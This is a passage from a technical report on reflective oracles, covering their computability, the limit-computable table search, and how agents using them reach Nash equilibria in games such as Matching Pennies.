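A machine that loops forever on every input and makes no queries also forms a closed set by itself, and any answers about it that have a single crossover value on each input are consistent. Choose any probability measure μ on infinite bit sequences. For each history x, set the looping machine's crossover value to μ(1|x), the probability that the next bit is 1. (If μ gives x probability 0, any value will do.) The oracle that extends these answers completes the looping machine to exactly μ, and a binary search recovers μ's conditional probabilities to any precision. Every such measure is therefore computable from some reflective oracle, as Wyeth and colleagues conclude.

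For example, μ could assign probability 1 to the sequence whose n-th bit is 1 if the n-th ordinary program halts and 0 otherwise. A machine with the resulting oracle can solve the halting problem for ordinary programs, but not for all machines that query the same oracle. If μ is not limit computable, the oracle isn't either, so only some reflective oracles are limit computable.

No single oracle makes every measure computable, because there are uncountably many measures but only countably many machines, and a given oracle completes each machine to one measure. There are uncountably many measures even among those that put all their probability on a single sequence. The hypothesis class of a learner with a reflective oracle therefore depends on which oracle it has, so Kusum fixes one oracle throughout.

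### What can be computed from every reflective oracle

Wyeth and colleagues also prove that every estimable measure ν is computable from all reflective oracles, and that the same machine works with every oracle. After a history x, the machine estimates the ratio ν(xα)/ν(x) for each possible next symbol α and samples a symbol with these probabilities. If ν(x) is above 0, the machine halts with probability 1, so completion changes nothing. If ν(x) is 0, the machine may run forever, and different oracles may complete it differently. This doesn't affect the measure, because ν gives probability 0 to every continuation of x.

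They leave open whether any other measures are computable from every reflective oracle. A standard technique from computability theory suggests there are none. The sketch below, which is not from the literature, applies this technique to step reflective oracles.

The eval table contains all the completed probabilities, so any measure computable with a reflective oracle is also computable from the oracle's two tables. Suppose one program computed a measure μ from the tables of every reflective oracle. An algorithm with no oracle could then run this program on all candidate tables in parallel, reading more digits of each as it went. It could discard any candidate that breaks a rule, since it can detect the violation after reading enough digits. Because the space is compact, the results from the remaining candidates would eventually agree to any desired precision, and the algorithm would estimate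 μ without an oracle. Therefore, if μ is not estimable, every program fails to compute it from at least one reflective oracle.

Every oracle might still allow μ to be computed, but with different programs for different oracles. In 1972, Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare dealt with this problem for collections of bit sequences whose non-members an algorithm can eventually detect. They ruled out one program at a time, each time narrowing the collection without emptying it. The post *the consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting* applies a related result, the low basis theorem, to a simpler oracle that gives correct answers about programs that halt and arbitrary answers about programs that don't. It concludes that at least one such oracle is too weak to solve the halting problem. If Jockusch and Soare's method carries over to the two tables, as it appears to, every measure that is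 not estimable has a reflective oracle from which no machine can compute it.

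## Why no algorithm computes a reflective oracle

Fan's theorem guarantees that reflective oracles exist, but no algorithm computes one, even roughly. Leike and colleagues note this in one sentence, as a variation on another proof in their paper, and the full argument is short.

Suppose some algorithm can estimate a reflective oracle O. Given any query (T, x, p), it halts and returns a number within ⅓ of O(T, x, p). Let C be a machine that does the following on input x:

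1. It obtains its own source code, as the recursion theorem allows.
2. It runs the algorithm on the query (C, x, ½) and gets an estimate e.
3. It outputs 0 if e is above ½, and 1 otherwise.

C runs the algorithm instead of calling the oracle, and it flips no coins, so it outputs the same bit on every run. C always halts because the algorithm always halts.

- If C outputs 1, then λ(1|x) = 1, which is above ½. The first reflective condition requires O(C, x, ½) = 1, so e is at least ⅔. But then C outputs 0.
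- If C outputs 0, then λ(0|x) = 1, which is above 1 − ½. The second condition requires O(C, x, ½) = 0, so e is at most ⅓. But then C outputs 1.

Both cases are contradictory, so the algorithm cannot exist.

Any algorithm that always returns a number between 0 and 1 must be off by at least ½ on some query. Suppose we build C from such an algorithm. The correct value for the query about C is 1 if the algorithm returns ½ or less, and 0 if it returns more than ½, so the error is at least ½. An algorithm that always returns ½ is never off by more than ½, so no algorithm has a smaller worst-case error.

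Many reflective oracles exist, but the algorithm computes none of them. C makes no oracle calls, so its output doesn't depend on the oracle. All reflective oracles therefore give the same answer about C, and the algorithm gives a different one.

A programmer could run C to find the correct answer about it, then add that answer to the algorithm as a special case. But the amended algorithm would still give a wrong answer about a new machine C, built from that algorithm in the same way.

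### Guessing the output of ordinary programs

The proof uses the reflective conditions only for ordinary deterministic programs at the threshold ½. The oracle would therefore be uncomputable even if it never had to answer questions about machines that use it.

*The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* (Taylor, 2024) studies this simpler task of guessing whether a program returns true or false, with either guess allowed if the program runs forever. Rounding a reflective oracle's answer probabilities at the threshold ½ to 0 or 1 solves this problem. According to a comment on Taylor's post, an oracle is strong enough for consistent guessing exactly when it is strong enough to compute a model of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

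One half of this equivalence is easy to see. We go through the statements of arithmetic in order. For each one, we write a program that searches for a proof or a disproof from the axioms and the statements accepted so far, and returns true or false accordingly. We accept the statement if the guess about this program is "true", and its negation otherwise. If neither a proof nor a disproof exists, the program runs forever, and either guess is consistent with everything accepted before. The result is a consistent set that contains each statement of arithmetic or its negation, and a standard construction turns it into a model. Gödel and Rosser showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can produce such a set, which gives a second proof that reflective oracles are uncomputable.

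The same reasoning shows that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute some probability measures that no algorithm can estimate. Wyeth and colleagues state this as a consequence of diagonalisation. As an example constructed for this report, let G be a machine that, after a history of n bits, runs ordinary program number n and outputs the bit it returns, if any. The oracle completes G to a measure. If an algorithm could estimate this measure, it could build a sequence by repeatedly estimating the next bit's probability to within ¼ and choosing the bit that looks more likely. Whenever program n returns a bit, the completed measure gives that bit probability 1, so the algorithm chooses it. The algorithm would therefore solve the consistent guessing problem, which no algorithm can do.

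### Why the liar machine causes no contradiction

Like the liar machine L, C outputs the opposite of an answer about itself. L receives a single random answer from the oracle, so its output probability changes gradually with the oracle's answer probability, and the two can be consistent at ½. C instead receives an estimate of the answer probability, and its output jumps from 1 to 0 as the estimate passes ½, so no answer probability is consistent with C's output.

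A machine with access to the oracle can also estimate the oracle's answer probabilities by binary search, but substituting it for C does not prove that no reflective oracle exists. The following calculation, which is not in the literature, shows why.

Let B be a machine that uses the search to estimate O(B, x, ½), then outputs 0 if the estimate is above ½ and 1 otherwise. The search runs on a small program that sends the query (B, x, ½) to the oracle and outputs the answer. The search first queries the oracle on whether this program outputs 1 with probability above ½. If the oracle answers 1, the search stays in the upper half of the interval, so the estimate is above ½ and B outputs 0. If the oracle answers 0, the estimate is below ½ and B outputs 1.

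B's output therefore depends on one oracle answer, just as L's does. The only consistent solution is that O(B, x, ½) = ½ and that the first answer in the search is 1 half the time. B's estimate is slightly above ½ on some runs and slightly below on others. Both estimates are accurate, but they lead to different outputs. An algorithm without the oracle returns the same estimate every time, so C has no such randomness.

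*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (SamEisenstat, 2017) compares two ways of escaping diagonalisation. Reflective oracles answer at random, while universal Turing machines may run forever. An algorithm that estimated a reflective oracle would always halt and always return the same result, so it could not escape in either way.

### Sampling answers with coin flips

Programs that use an oracle receive only its answers, not the probabilities behind them. So an algorithm might be able to flip coins and return 1 with the same probability as the oracle, without computing that probability. Suppose such a sampler exists and halts with probability 1 on every query. The liar machine could use it in place of the oracle and would still output each bit with probability 1/2.

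However, a deterministic machine can approximate the sampler's probabilities. The argument for this is derived here and is not a published result. The machine runs the sampler for k steps on each of the 2ᵏ possible sequences of k coin flips. If a fraction u of the runs have returned 1 and a fraction v have returned 0, the probability that the sampler returns 1 lies between u and 1 − v. For example, if u = 0.45 and v = 0.35, it lies between 0.45 and 0.65. Because the sampler halts with probability 1, the gap between these bounds shrinks toward 0 as k grows and eventually falls below ⅓. The midpoint between the bounds is then a good enough estimate for C, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

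The proof doesn't require the sampler to halt with probability 1. Suppose only that it has a nonzero chance of halting on every query and never returns an answer that the oracle would never give. Let C run the sampler on the query about C, trying all sequences of coin flips in parallel until one run returns a bit, and then output the other bit. If the sampler returns 1, C always outputs 0, so the oracle must always answer 0 about C, and the sampler's answer contradicts the second assumption. If the sampler returns 0, the same argument applies with the bits swapped.

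### Tolerating errors

One might also hope to make the oracle computable by asking less of it. An agent rarely needs to know whether a probability is 0.500 or 0.501, so we could let the oracle answer freely whenever the threshold is close to the true probability. For some tolerance δ, the two conditions become:

- If λ(1|x) > p + δ, then O(T, x, p) = 1.
- If λ(0|x) > 1 − p + δ, then O(T, x, p) = 0.

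This does not make the oracle computable for any δ below ½. C outputs one of the bits with probability 1, which is above ½ + δ, so the weaker conditions still determine the oracle's answer about C. At δ = ½ the task is trivial, because an oracle can meet both conditions for every machine by answering 1 at every threshold below ½ and 0 at every other threshold.

Allowing occasional wrong answers does not make the oracle computable either, for the same reason. Suppose the oracle only has to give the required answer 60% of the time. Its probability of answering 1 about C is then at least 0.6 or at most 0.4, and an estimate within 0.05 distinguishes the two cases. C can again output the opposite of the required answer. The arguments for these two variants are also derived here from the definition.

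### Approximating the oracle from below

The proof about C rules out the first two of the four levels of computability, computable and estimable. The third level, lower semicomputable, requires only guesses that converge to the right value without ever decreasing. C can't use such guesses directly, because while its guess about O(C, x, ½) is below ½, C has no way to determine whether a later guess will be higher. If C waits forever, the definition doesn't constrain the oracle's answer.

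A second query solves this problem. This argument is also not from the literature. Let a = O(C, x, ½), and let N be a program that queries the oracle on (C, x, ½) and outputs the opposite answer. N outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a is below ⅔, this probability is above ⅓, so O(N, x, ⅓) = 1.

Let C compute guesses from below for both O(C, x, ½) and O(N, x, ⅓) until one of them exceeds ½. C outputs 0 if the guess for O(C, x, ½) does so first, and 1 if the guess for O(N, x, ⅓) does. One of them must eventually exceed ½, because either a is at least ⅔ or O(N, x, ⅓) is 1. C therefore always halts with a fixed output.

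If the output is 0, then a must be 0, but a guess from below has already put it above ½, which is impossible. If the output is 1, then a must be 1, so N always outputs 0 and O(N, x, ⅓) must be 0, but again a guess from below has already put it above ½. So no reflective oracle is lower semicomputable. This leaves only the last level, limit computability, which some reflective oracles do reach. C can't exploit guesses that may go up and down, because it cannot determine when a guess is good enough to act on.

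All these arguments require that C can run the algorithm that is supposed to compute the oracle, and that the oracle is correct about C. Both conditions can still be met at lower precision. But the arguments no longer apply if the oracle only has to be correct about a limited set of machines, none of which can run the oracle's own algorithm. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes computable oracles of this kind, which answer correctly only about machines that run for a short enough time.

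### Do reflective oracles solve the halting problem?

The best-known uncomputable oracle is the halting oracle, which decides whether a program halts. Leike and colleagues prove a corollary titled "Reflective Oracles are not Halting Oracles". It considers machines that take a program as input and output 1 with probability above ½ if the program halts and below ½ if it does not. The corollary states that no single machine does this for every program and every reflective oracle. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), repeats the statement.

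Read literally, the statement is false, though the repair is easy. (This observation comes from checking the proof, not from a published correction.) Let T simply run s and output 1 if s halts. If s never halts, T never halts either, and its probability of outputting 1 is 0, which is below ½. This T has the stated property with every oracle, but it doesn't decide halting, because it never outputs 0. The proof requires T to output 0 with probability above ½ whenever s does not halt. With that requirement the corollary is correct, and the proof goes as follows:

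1. Suppose T exists, and let O be a limit-computable reflective oracle.
2. By the reflective conditions, O(T, s, ½) is exactly 1 if s halts and exactly 0 if it does not. A machine with access to O can therefore solve the halting problem with one query, and the answer is never random.
3. Such a machine can also compute O's answer probabilities. Since O is limit computable, some algorithm produces guesses g₁, g₂, g₃, … that converge to the probability in question. For each k in turn, the machine considers a program that searches for a later guess more than ⅓ away from gₖ, and determines whether that program halts. Once it finds a k for which the program does not halt, all later guesses are within ⅓ of gₖ, and so is their limit.
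4. Let T′ be a machine that does this for the query about T′ itself at the threshold ½, then outputs 0 if the estimate is above ½ and 1 otherwise. Every oracle answer that T′ uses is fixed, so T′ always halts with the same output. It leads to the same contradiction as C.

Step 3 depends on the choice of a limit-computable oracle. With a halting oracle, T′ can find the limit of a computable sequence of guesses, but it cannot compute an oracle that has no such sequence.

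The corollary rules out only a single machine that decides halting with every reflective oracle. It would hold even if each oracle had its own machine that did. The proof gives the stronger result that no machine decides halting with even one limit-computable reflective oracle, but it does not cover other reflective oracles.

### A reflective oracle that does decide halting

Some of those other oracles do solve the halting problem. As before, we can build one by fixing its answers about a machine W that runs forever and makes no queries. For each ordinary program s, the oracle answers 1 to (W, s, p) at every threshold p below 1 if s halts, and 0 at every threshold p above 0 if it does not. A machine V can then decide without error whether a given s halts by sending the query (W, s, ½) and outputting the answer.

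This is compatible with the corollary because V's output depends on the choice of oracle. Another reflective oracle may answer 0 to every query about W at thresholds above 0, and with that oracle V outputs 0 for every program, even though V's text and W's behaviour are unchanged.

The proof of the corollary also shows that the special oracle is not limit computable, although the answers about W are. If it were, a machine could use V to solve the halting problem, use the halting problem to compute the oracle, and then contradict the oracle's answer about that machine. For consistent guessing, by contrast, a limit-computable oracle can solve the halting problem. As Taylor notes, a machine with a halting oracle can easily make consistent guesses, and halting is limit computable. A consistent guessing oracle only has to be right about ordinary programs, while a reflective oracle also has to be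 right about machines that use it.

Leike and colleagues explain their corollary by saying that randomised answers remove the information needed to decide halting. The oracle built from W counts against this explanation, since it answers at random about the liar machine and still decides halting. Taylor's result also counts against it, because consistent guessing oracles never randomise, yet no single machine can decide halting with all of them. Both kinds of oracle are free to give any answer about a program that never halts.

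Taylor proves that no single machine can turn every consistent guessing oracle into a halting oracle. Suppose a machine halts whichever consistent guessing oracle it uses. Taylor writes logical axioms that describe the possible oracle answers and the machine's steps, and shows that a finite proof from these axioms establishes that the machine halts. A search through all proofs will eventually find it. If one machine could turn every consistent guessing oracle into a halting oracle, the same search could confirm halting for any machine that uses a halting oracle, by treating it as a machine that uses consistent guesses. A halting oracle could determine whether the search succeeds, and so decide halting for machines that use a halting oracle, which is impossible by diagonalisation.

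A comment on the post adds that some reflective oracles are "low", meaning that the halting problem for machines using the oracle is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. A low oracle can't solve the ordinary halting problem. If it could, a machine with a halting oracle could decide halting for all machines with a halting oracle, which is impossible.

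## How a reflective oracle can be computed in the limit

No algorithm computes a reflective oracle, even roughly, but Leike and colleagues found an algorithm whose successive guesses converge to one. It builds finite tables of rounded answers, tests each table by running machines for a limited number of steps, and backtracks when it cannot extend a table.

### Tables of rounded answers

Every query (T, x, p) is a finite text, so a program can list the queries in a fixed order q₁, q₂, q₃, …. A k-partial oracle is a table with one entry for each of the first k queries. Each entry is a guess at the probability that the oracle answers 1 to that query, rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). At k = 1 the table has one entry, which can be 0, ½ or 1. At k = 2 it has two entries, and each can be 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. As k grows, the table covers more queries and the rounding becomes finer.

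To test a table, the algorithm runs the machines in the first k queries with the table in place of the oracle. Because the table is incomplete and inexact, these runs follow special rules:

- A run stops after k steps.
- If the machine makes a query that is not in the table, the run stops without output.
- If the machine makes a query with entry a, it receives the answer 1 with probability a − 2^(−k) and the answer 0 with probability 1 − a − 2^(−k), where a negative value counts as 0. Otherwise the run stops without output.

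For example, with k = 3 and an entry of ⅝, the machine receives a 1 half the time and a 0 a quarter of the time. In the remaining quarter of cases the run stops. The amount 2^(−k) is a discount for the table's inaccuracy. (This value comes from the later version of the proof by Wyeth and colleagues; Leike and colleagues used half as much.)

These rules can only reduce the probability of an output. So if the true answer probabilities are within 2^(−k) of the entries, a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.6 in the test outputs 1 with probability at least 0.6 when it uses the real oracle.

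Let λₖ(1|x) and λₖ(0|x) be the output probabilities in the test. The table passes if it meets the reflective conditions for each of its k queries (T, x, p):

- If λₖ(1|x) > p, the entry for the query is 1.
- If λₖ(0|x) > 1 − p, the entry for the query is 0.

A program can check this in finite time. A run of k steps uses at most k coin flips, so the program has to try at most 2ᵏ sequences of flips for each machine, along with the possible oracle answers.

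The liar machine L, which outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer about itself, shows how the test narrows down an entry. (This calculation follows directly from the rules but is not in either paper.) If a is the entry for L at threshold ½, then once k is large enough for L to finish, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − a − 2^(−k) in the test and 0 with probability a − 2^(−k). The table fails if either probability is above ½, so a must be within 2^(−k) of ½. At k = 10, only 511/1024, 512/1024 and 513/1024 remain. At smaller k, where L does not finish, both probabilities are 0 and the test accepts any entry.

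### Extending a table and backtracking

A (k+1)-partial oracle extends a k-partial oracle if their k shared entries each differ by at most 2^(−k−1), which is one step on the finer grid. An entry of ½ at level 1 can therefore become ¼, ½ or ¾ at level 2. The search starts with a table at level 1 and repeatedly moves to an extension that passes the test. If no extension passes, it goes back one level and tries another table there.

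The permitted changes halve at every level, so after level k an entry can move by at most 2^(−k−1) + 2^(−k−2) + … = 2^(−k). This can make an early mistake impossible to correct later. Suppose q₁ is the query about L, and L needs 20 steps to finish. The search may set the entry to 0 at level 2, and L can't make the tables fail before level 20. The entry must then be within 2^(−20) of ½, but an entry that was 0 at level 2 is still below ¼. Changing the table at level 19 or 18 doesn't help, so the search has to work through every continuation of the bad entry before it returns to level 2 and changes it.

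### Why the search converges to a reflective oracle

The search can always find a table that passes the test. Leike and colleagues prove this from the theorem that a reflective oracle O exists. For each k, they round O's answer probabilities for the first k queries to the nearest multiple of 2^(−k). The rounding error is at most 2^(−k−1), which the discount offsets, so no output is more probable in the test than with O. If λₖ(1|x) is above p, the probability of output 1 with O is also above p. O must then answer 1 with certainty, and rounding does not change a probability of 1. The same reasoning applies to the second condition, so the rounded table passes.

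The rounded tables also extend one another. Two successive entries for the same query are both close to the same number, so they differ by at most 2^(−k−1) + 2^(−k−2). Their difference is a whole multiple of 2^(−k−1), so it is at most 2^(−k−1). An infinite chain of passing tables therefore exists. Leike and colleagues call their proof constructive, which is true of the search but not of the existence theorem used to show that the chain exists.

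Each level has only finitely many tables. The search abandons a table only when all its continuations have failed, so it never abandons one that begins an infinite chain. Level 1 has three tables, so the search settles on one after at most two switches. Level 2 then settles for the same reason, then level 3, and so on. The settled tables form an infinite chain, and the entries for any query converge along it because the permitted changes shrink quickly.

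To see that the limit O is reflective, suppose that T, run with O, outputs 1 on input x with probability above p. Then there is a number t such that T outputs 1 within t steps with probability above p. In t steps T can make only finitely many different queries. As k grows, the tables eventually include all of these queries, the entries for them converge to O's answer probabilities, and the discount shrinks to 0. So λₖ(1|x) is above p from some level on. At all these levels the entry for (T, x, p) must be 1, so O(T, x, p) = 1. The second reflective condition follows in the same way.

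For a single query, an algorithm can run the search for n steps and return the query's entry in the longest table reached so far. As n increases, the returned values converge to the oracle's answer probability.

### The later version of the proof

Wyeth and colleagues repeat the construction with several changes. The post announcing their paper, *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, describes it as a journal version of the 2016 paper that had not yet appeared in a journal.

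The larger discount corrects an error in a lemma by Leike and colleagues, which states that a machine's output probability in the test never falls when the search extends a table. The lemma is false with their discount of 2^(−k−1). For example, suppose a machine makes one query and outputs the answer. If the entry for that query is ⅝ at level 3 and 9/16 at level 4, the machine's probability of outputting 1 falls from ⅝ − 1/16 = 18/32 to 9/16 − 1/32 = 17/32. With the larger discount, it is ½ at both levels.

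An entry can fall by 2^(−k−1) between levels k and k + 1, so the discount has to shrink by at least that much. The discount 2^(−k) shrinks by exactly this amount, but 2^(−k−1) shrinks by only half as much. The inequality printed in the 2016 proof is the one for the larger discount, 2^(−k), so the slip is probably in the definition.

The 2016 theorem still holds, because the argument given above for the limit doesn't use the lemma. The lemma does make the search more efficient. If output probabilities never fall, a table that fails because of a wrong entry has no passing extension, because the output probability that caused the failure stays above the threshold and the remaining steps are too small to bring the entry to the required 0 or 1. With the smaller discount, the search may discard tables that have passing extensions. This check of the lemma and its consequence for the search are not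 from the literature.

Both papers state that there are exactly two 1-partial oracles. Their definition gives three, but the proof does not depend on the number. Leike and colleagues also describe the tables as a tree, but an entry of ¼ at level 2 can come from either 0 or ½ at level 1, so different routes can lead to the same table. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links without loops. They note that the search need not return to a table once it has exhausted that table's continuations.

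Their main extension is to step reflective oracles with any finite set of output symbols. Each query now has a separate entry for each symbol. A table must still pass the reflective test, and for every machine and input in the table it must also meet these conditions:

- For each symbol, the entries never rise as the threshold rises, and at most one threshold has an entry other than 0 or 1.
- Take the highest threshold with entry 1 for each symbol. These thresholds add up to at most 1.
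- Take the lowest threshold with entry 0 for each symbol. These thresholds add up to at least 1.

If a symbol has no entry of 1 yet, its highest threshold counts as 0. If it has no entry of 0, its lowest threshold counts as 1.

If a machine with the symbols rock, paper and scissors runs forever, the reflective test allows any entries. A table with entry 1 at threshold 0.4 for all three symbols still fails, because the thresholds add up to 1.2. A table with entry 0 at threshold 0.3 for all three also fails, because the thresholds add up to only 0.9.

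Every rational threshold eventually appears in the growing list of queries, so for each symbol, the highest threshold with entry 1 and the lowest with entry 0 converge to the same crossover value. Across the symbols, the highest thresholds with entry 1 never sum to more than 1, and the lowest with entry 0 never sum to less than 1, so the crossover values sum to exactly 1. The exceptional threshold also stays the same from level to level, because an entry strictly between 0 and 1 starts at least 2^(−k) from either, and any finite number of later changes adds up to less than that.

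### How many tables there are

A table at level k has k entries with 2ᵏ + 1 possible values each, so there are (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ tables. A single table has fewer extensions, because each old entry has at most three possible new values and only the new entry has 2^(k+1) + 1. The figures below follow from the definition for two output symbols.

| Level k | Tables at this level | Most extensions of one table |
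|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 25 | 81 |
| 3 | 729 | 459 |
| 5 | about 39 million | 15,795 |
| 10 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 121 million |

A computer that tested a billion tables per second would need about 40 trillion years to test every table at level 10. That level covers only ten queries and tests each machine for only ten steps, hardly enough for a machine to obtain its own source code. With three output symbols, each table has three times as many entries, so level 5 has about 6 × 10²² tables before the extra conditions exclude any.

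These numbers count all possible tables, and with luck a search might test only a small fraction of them. But the search goes as deep as it can before changing an early entry, so an early entry that fails only at level 20 can lead to an enormous number of tests. The algorithm is useful for proving limit computability but impractical for finding answers.

### When an answer is final

There is a computable bound on how often the search changes its table at a given level. If it never returns to an exhausted table, it can change the table at level k at most (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ − 1 times, which is 24 times at level 2. But if it has made three changes and then none for a million steps, there is no way to tell whether it will make a fourth.

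No computable function bounds how long the search takes to settle. If one did, a program could run the search long enough to guarantee that level k had settled, then read off any of the first k answer probabilities to within 2^(−k). The oracle would then be estimable, which the diagonal argument rules out.

Knowing the settling times is enough to solve the halting problem. The proof below is not from the literature, but it uses the same kind of self-reference as earlier proofs.

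1. Given an ordinary program s, let E be a machine that runs s. If s never halts, neither does E. If s halts after t steps, E runs the search for t steps and reads the current entry for the query (E, x, ½) at level k. It outputs 0 if the entry is above ½ and 1 otherwise. (If there is no entry yet, it outputs 1.) Here k is the position of that query in the list, or 2 if the query comes first.
2. Suppose level k has settled after m steps of the search, and suppose s halts after t steps, where t is at least m. E then reads the final entry.
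3. If the final entry is above ½, E always outputs 0, so the limit oracle must answer 0 with certainty. But the entry is at least ½ + 2^(−k) and can move by at most 2^(−k) after level k, so the limit is at least ½.
4. If the final entry is at most ½, E always outputs 1, so the limit oracle must answer 1 with certainty. But the limit is at most ½ + 2^(−k), which is at most ¾.
5. Both cases are impossible, so if s halts at all, it does so in fewer than m steps. Running s for m steps therefore determines whether it ever halts.

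A device that gave even a rough upper bound on the settling times would thus be as powerful as a halting oracle.

Agents that approximate an oracle in this way have to stop the search at some point, and their tables may be incompatible if they stop at different points. For example, suppose a machine counts to 1,000 and then outputs 0. At level 500 the test never reaches the machine's output, so the entry for this machine at the threshold ½ may be 1. At level 2,000 the entry must be 0. An agent using the level-500 table would then expect the machine to output 1, while an agent using the level-2,000 table would expect 0.

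Even if both agents searched forever, they might converge to different oracles. For the machine R, which outputs the oracle's answer about itself unchanged, the test at the threshold ½ permits the entries 0 and 1 as well as those close to ½. The entry the search settles on depends on the order in which it tries the tables. To hold the same table at a given moment, two agents must agree on the order of the queries, the order of the tables, and when to stop. Limit computability does not ensure that they agree on any of these, although reasoning about equally powerful agents depends on a shared oracle.

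Another limitation is that a table at level k constrains only machines that finish within k steps, and the search that produces the table takes far longer. The table may therefore describe a short program that consults it through oracle calls, but not a program that runs the whole search before acting.

### How much computing power a reflective oracle requires

The passing tables and their extensions form a tree, in which a table appears once for every route that leads to it. A program can generate this tree, each table has finitely many extensions, and every infinite branch converges to a reflective oracle. Logicians call the set of infinite branches of such a tree an effectively closed set, and they have known since the 1970s how hard it is to find a member of one.

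Jockusch and Soare's low basis theorem, for which *Limit complexities revisited* (2008) gives a short proof, guarantees that every non-empty effectively closed set has a low member. A member is low if the halting problem for machines that can read it is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. The theorem applies to the set of branches of the tree of tables, so some reflective oracles are low. A comment on *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* makes the same claim without giving an argument.

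The usual proof constructs the low branch with the help of a halting oracle:

1. List all programs that can read a branch as data.
2. For the first program, determine whether the tree has an infinite branch on which the program runs forever.
3. If it does, discard all branches on which the program halts. If it doesn't, the program halts on every infinite branch, and the tree stays as it is.
4. Repeat this for each later program, using the branches that remain.

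A halting oracle can decide step 2, because if no such infinite branch exists, a program that searches the tree will eventually detect this. Infinite branches remain at every stage, so by compactness at least one survives all the stages. This branch is low, since the construction has determined, for every program, whether it halts when given the branch as an oracle. The branch is also limit computable, because a halting oracle can compute it. This is a second proof that some reflective oracle is limit computable, and it also shows that this one is too weak to solve the halting problem.

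The minimum power needed to compute a branch is that of a PA (Peano arithmetic) oracle. *Probabilistic Inductive Inference*, a survey of learning theory, defines PA oracles as those that can extend every partial computable function with values 0 and 1 to all inputs, which is the same task as consistent guessing. *Bad oracles in higher computability and randomness* (2019) notes that this is exactly the power needed to compute a member of any non-empty effectively closed set.

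An oracle for consistent guessing can therefore find an infinite branch of the tree. Given a table with an infinite chain of passing extensions, we compare two of its direct extensions, A and B, by using the oracle to guess the output of a program. The program explores the continuations of both in parallel and returns "B" if all of A's fail first, or "A" if all of B's do. If only one of the two has an infinite chain, the program halts and the oracle must guess that one. If both do, the program runs forever and either guess is fine. We then compare the chosen extension with the next one, and continue until none are left. At least one extension has an infinite chain, so the final choice has one too. Repeating this at every level produces a reflective oracle.

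Conversely, rounding the approximate answer probabilities that any reflective oracle's tables give at the threshold ½ produces consistent guesses. By the general theorem, computing the tables of some reflective oracle is therefore exactly as hard as consistent guessing, even though the oracle must also be right about programs that use it.

The backtracking search doesn't find a low branch. A program that can read the tables on which the search settles can find when level k settles by running the search until it reaches the same table there. It can then use machine E to solve the halting problem. General results point to the same conclusion. The search settles on the first infinite branch in its order, and a program can list the tables the search abandons. Such a branch is equivalent in power to a recursively enumerable set, one whose members a program can list. In *Degrees of Members of Π₁⁰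 Classes* (1972), Jockusch and Soare prove that every non-empty effectively closed set has such a member. They also conclude that no complete extension of Peano arithmetic is equivalent to a recursively enumerable set weaker than the halting problem.

This is consistent with the earlier result that no machine can decide halting with a limit-computable reflective oracle, because that result concerns machines that receive the oracle's random answers, while the argument here concerns programs that read a fixed sequence of tables. A machine with the oracle can estimate any answer probability to any precision, but when a probability lies between two grid values or exactly on a boundary, the rounding may differ from run to run. If the machine could recover the same branch on every run, it could read the entry about itself and always output the opposite, which no reflective oracle allows. The halting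 argument relies on the exact tables to recognise when the search has settled, and the oracle's answers do not determine those tables.

The tables are at least as useful as the oracle's answers. If a machine produces the same output on every run with the oracle, an ordinary program can compute that output from the tables by tracking the probabilities of all possible runs.

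## How agents with a reflective oracle decide and learn

An agent with a reflective oracle can choose between two actions with a single query. Its environment may contain other agents that choose the same way, and none of them has to simulate another. Fallenstein and colleagues give the construction for one decision, and the learning agents in later theory use it at every step.

### One decision

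Suppose an agent must choose action 0 or action 1. The world is a program that takes the agent's action and returns an outcome, and a utility function gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1. The world program may flip coins, query the oracle and contain other agents. Let u(0) and u(1) be the expected utilities of the two actions. The agent can't estimate them by running the world program many times, because another agent in that world might be doing the same, and the two would simulate each other forever.

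Instead, consider a machine E that does the following:

1. It runs the world program once with action 1 and once with action 0, and notes the utilities v₁ and v₀ of the two outcomes.
2. It outputs 1 with probability (v₁ − v₀ + 1)/2, and 0 otherwise.

E outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, averaged over everything random in the world. This probability is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. Without ever running E, the agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above ½ and takes the answer as its action.

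In an example from the paper, action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. If these outcomes have utilities 1 and 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. Because this is below ½, the oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the $20. The oracle may answer at random only when the agent is indifferent, as it would be if both actions earned $20 and the probability were exactly ½. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agent maximises expected utility if and only if the oracle meets the reflective conditions for this one query. An agent with more actions compares the first two, then the winner with the third, and so on.

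The infinite loop disappears because each agent makes one oracle call and stops. E runs the world program, which includes the other agents, but those agents only call the oracle. E therefore halts as long as the rest of the world program does.

### Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads and action 0 tails, with utility 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities that the two players choose heads. The first player wins if the sides match, so heads is worth x₂ to that player and tails is worth 1 − x₂. The first player's machine E₁ therefore outputs 1 with probability

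(x₂ − (1 − x₂) + 1)/2 = x₂.

The second player wins if the sides differ, so heads is worth 1 − x₁ and tails is worth x₁. By the same formula, E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − x₁.

Each player's action is the oracle's answer about that player's machine. If x₂ were above ½, the oracle would always answer 1 about E₁, so x₁ would be 1. Then E₂ would never output 1, and x₂ would be 0, a contradiction. If x₂ were below ½, then x₁ would be 0, E₂ would always output 1, and x₂ would be 1, again a contradiction. So x₂ = ½. The oracle may answer at random about E₂ only if E₂ outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so x₁ = ½ as well.

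Both players choose each of their two actions with probability ½, although nobody programmed that probability into their strategies. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers. Oracle calls are independent, so the players randomise independently of each other, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

The same holds for any finite game in which each player moves once. The players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is correct about the players' machines at the threshold ½. Every reflective oracle therefore leads the players to a Nash equilibrium. By the extension theorem, every Nash equilibrium also arises from some reflective oracle.

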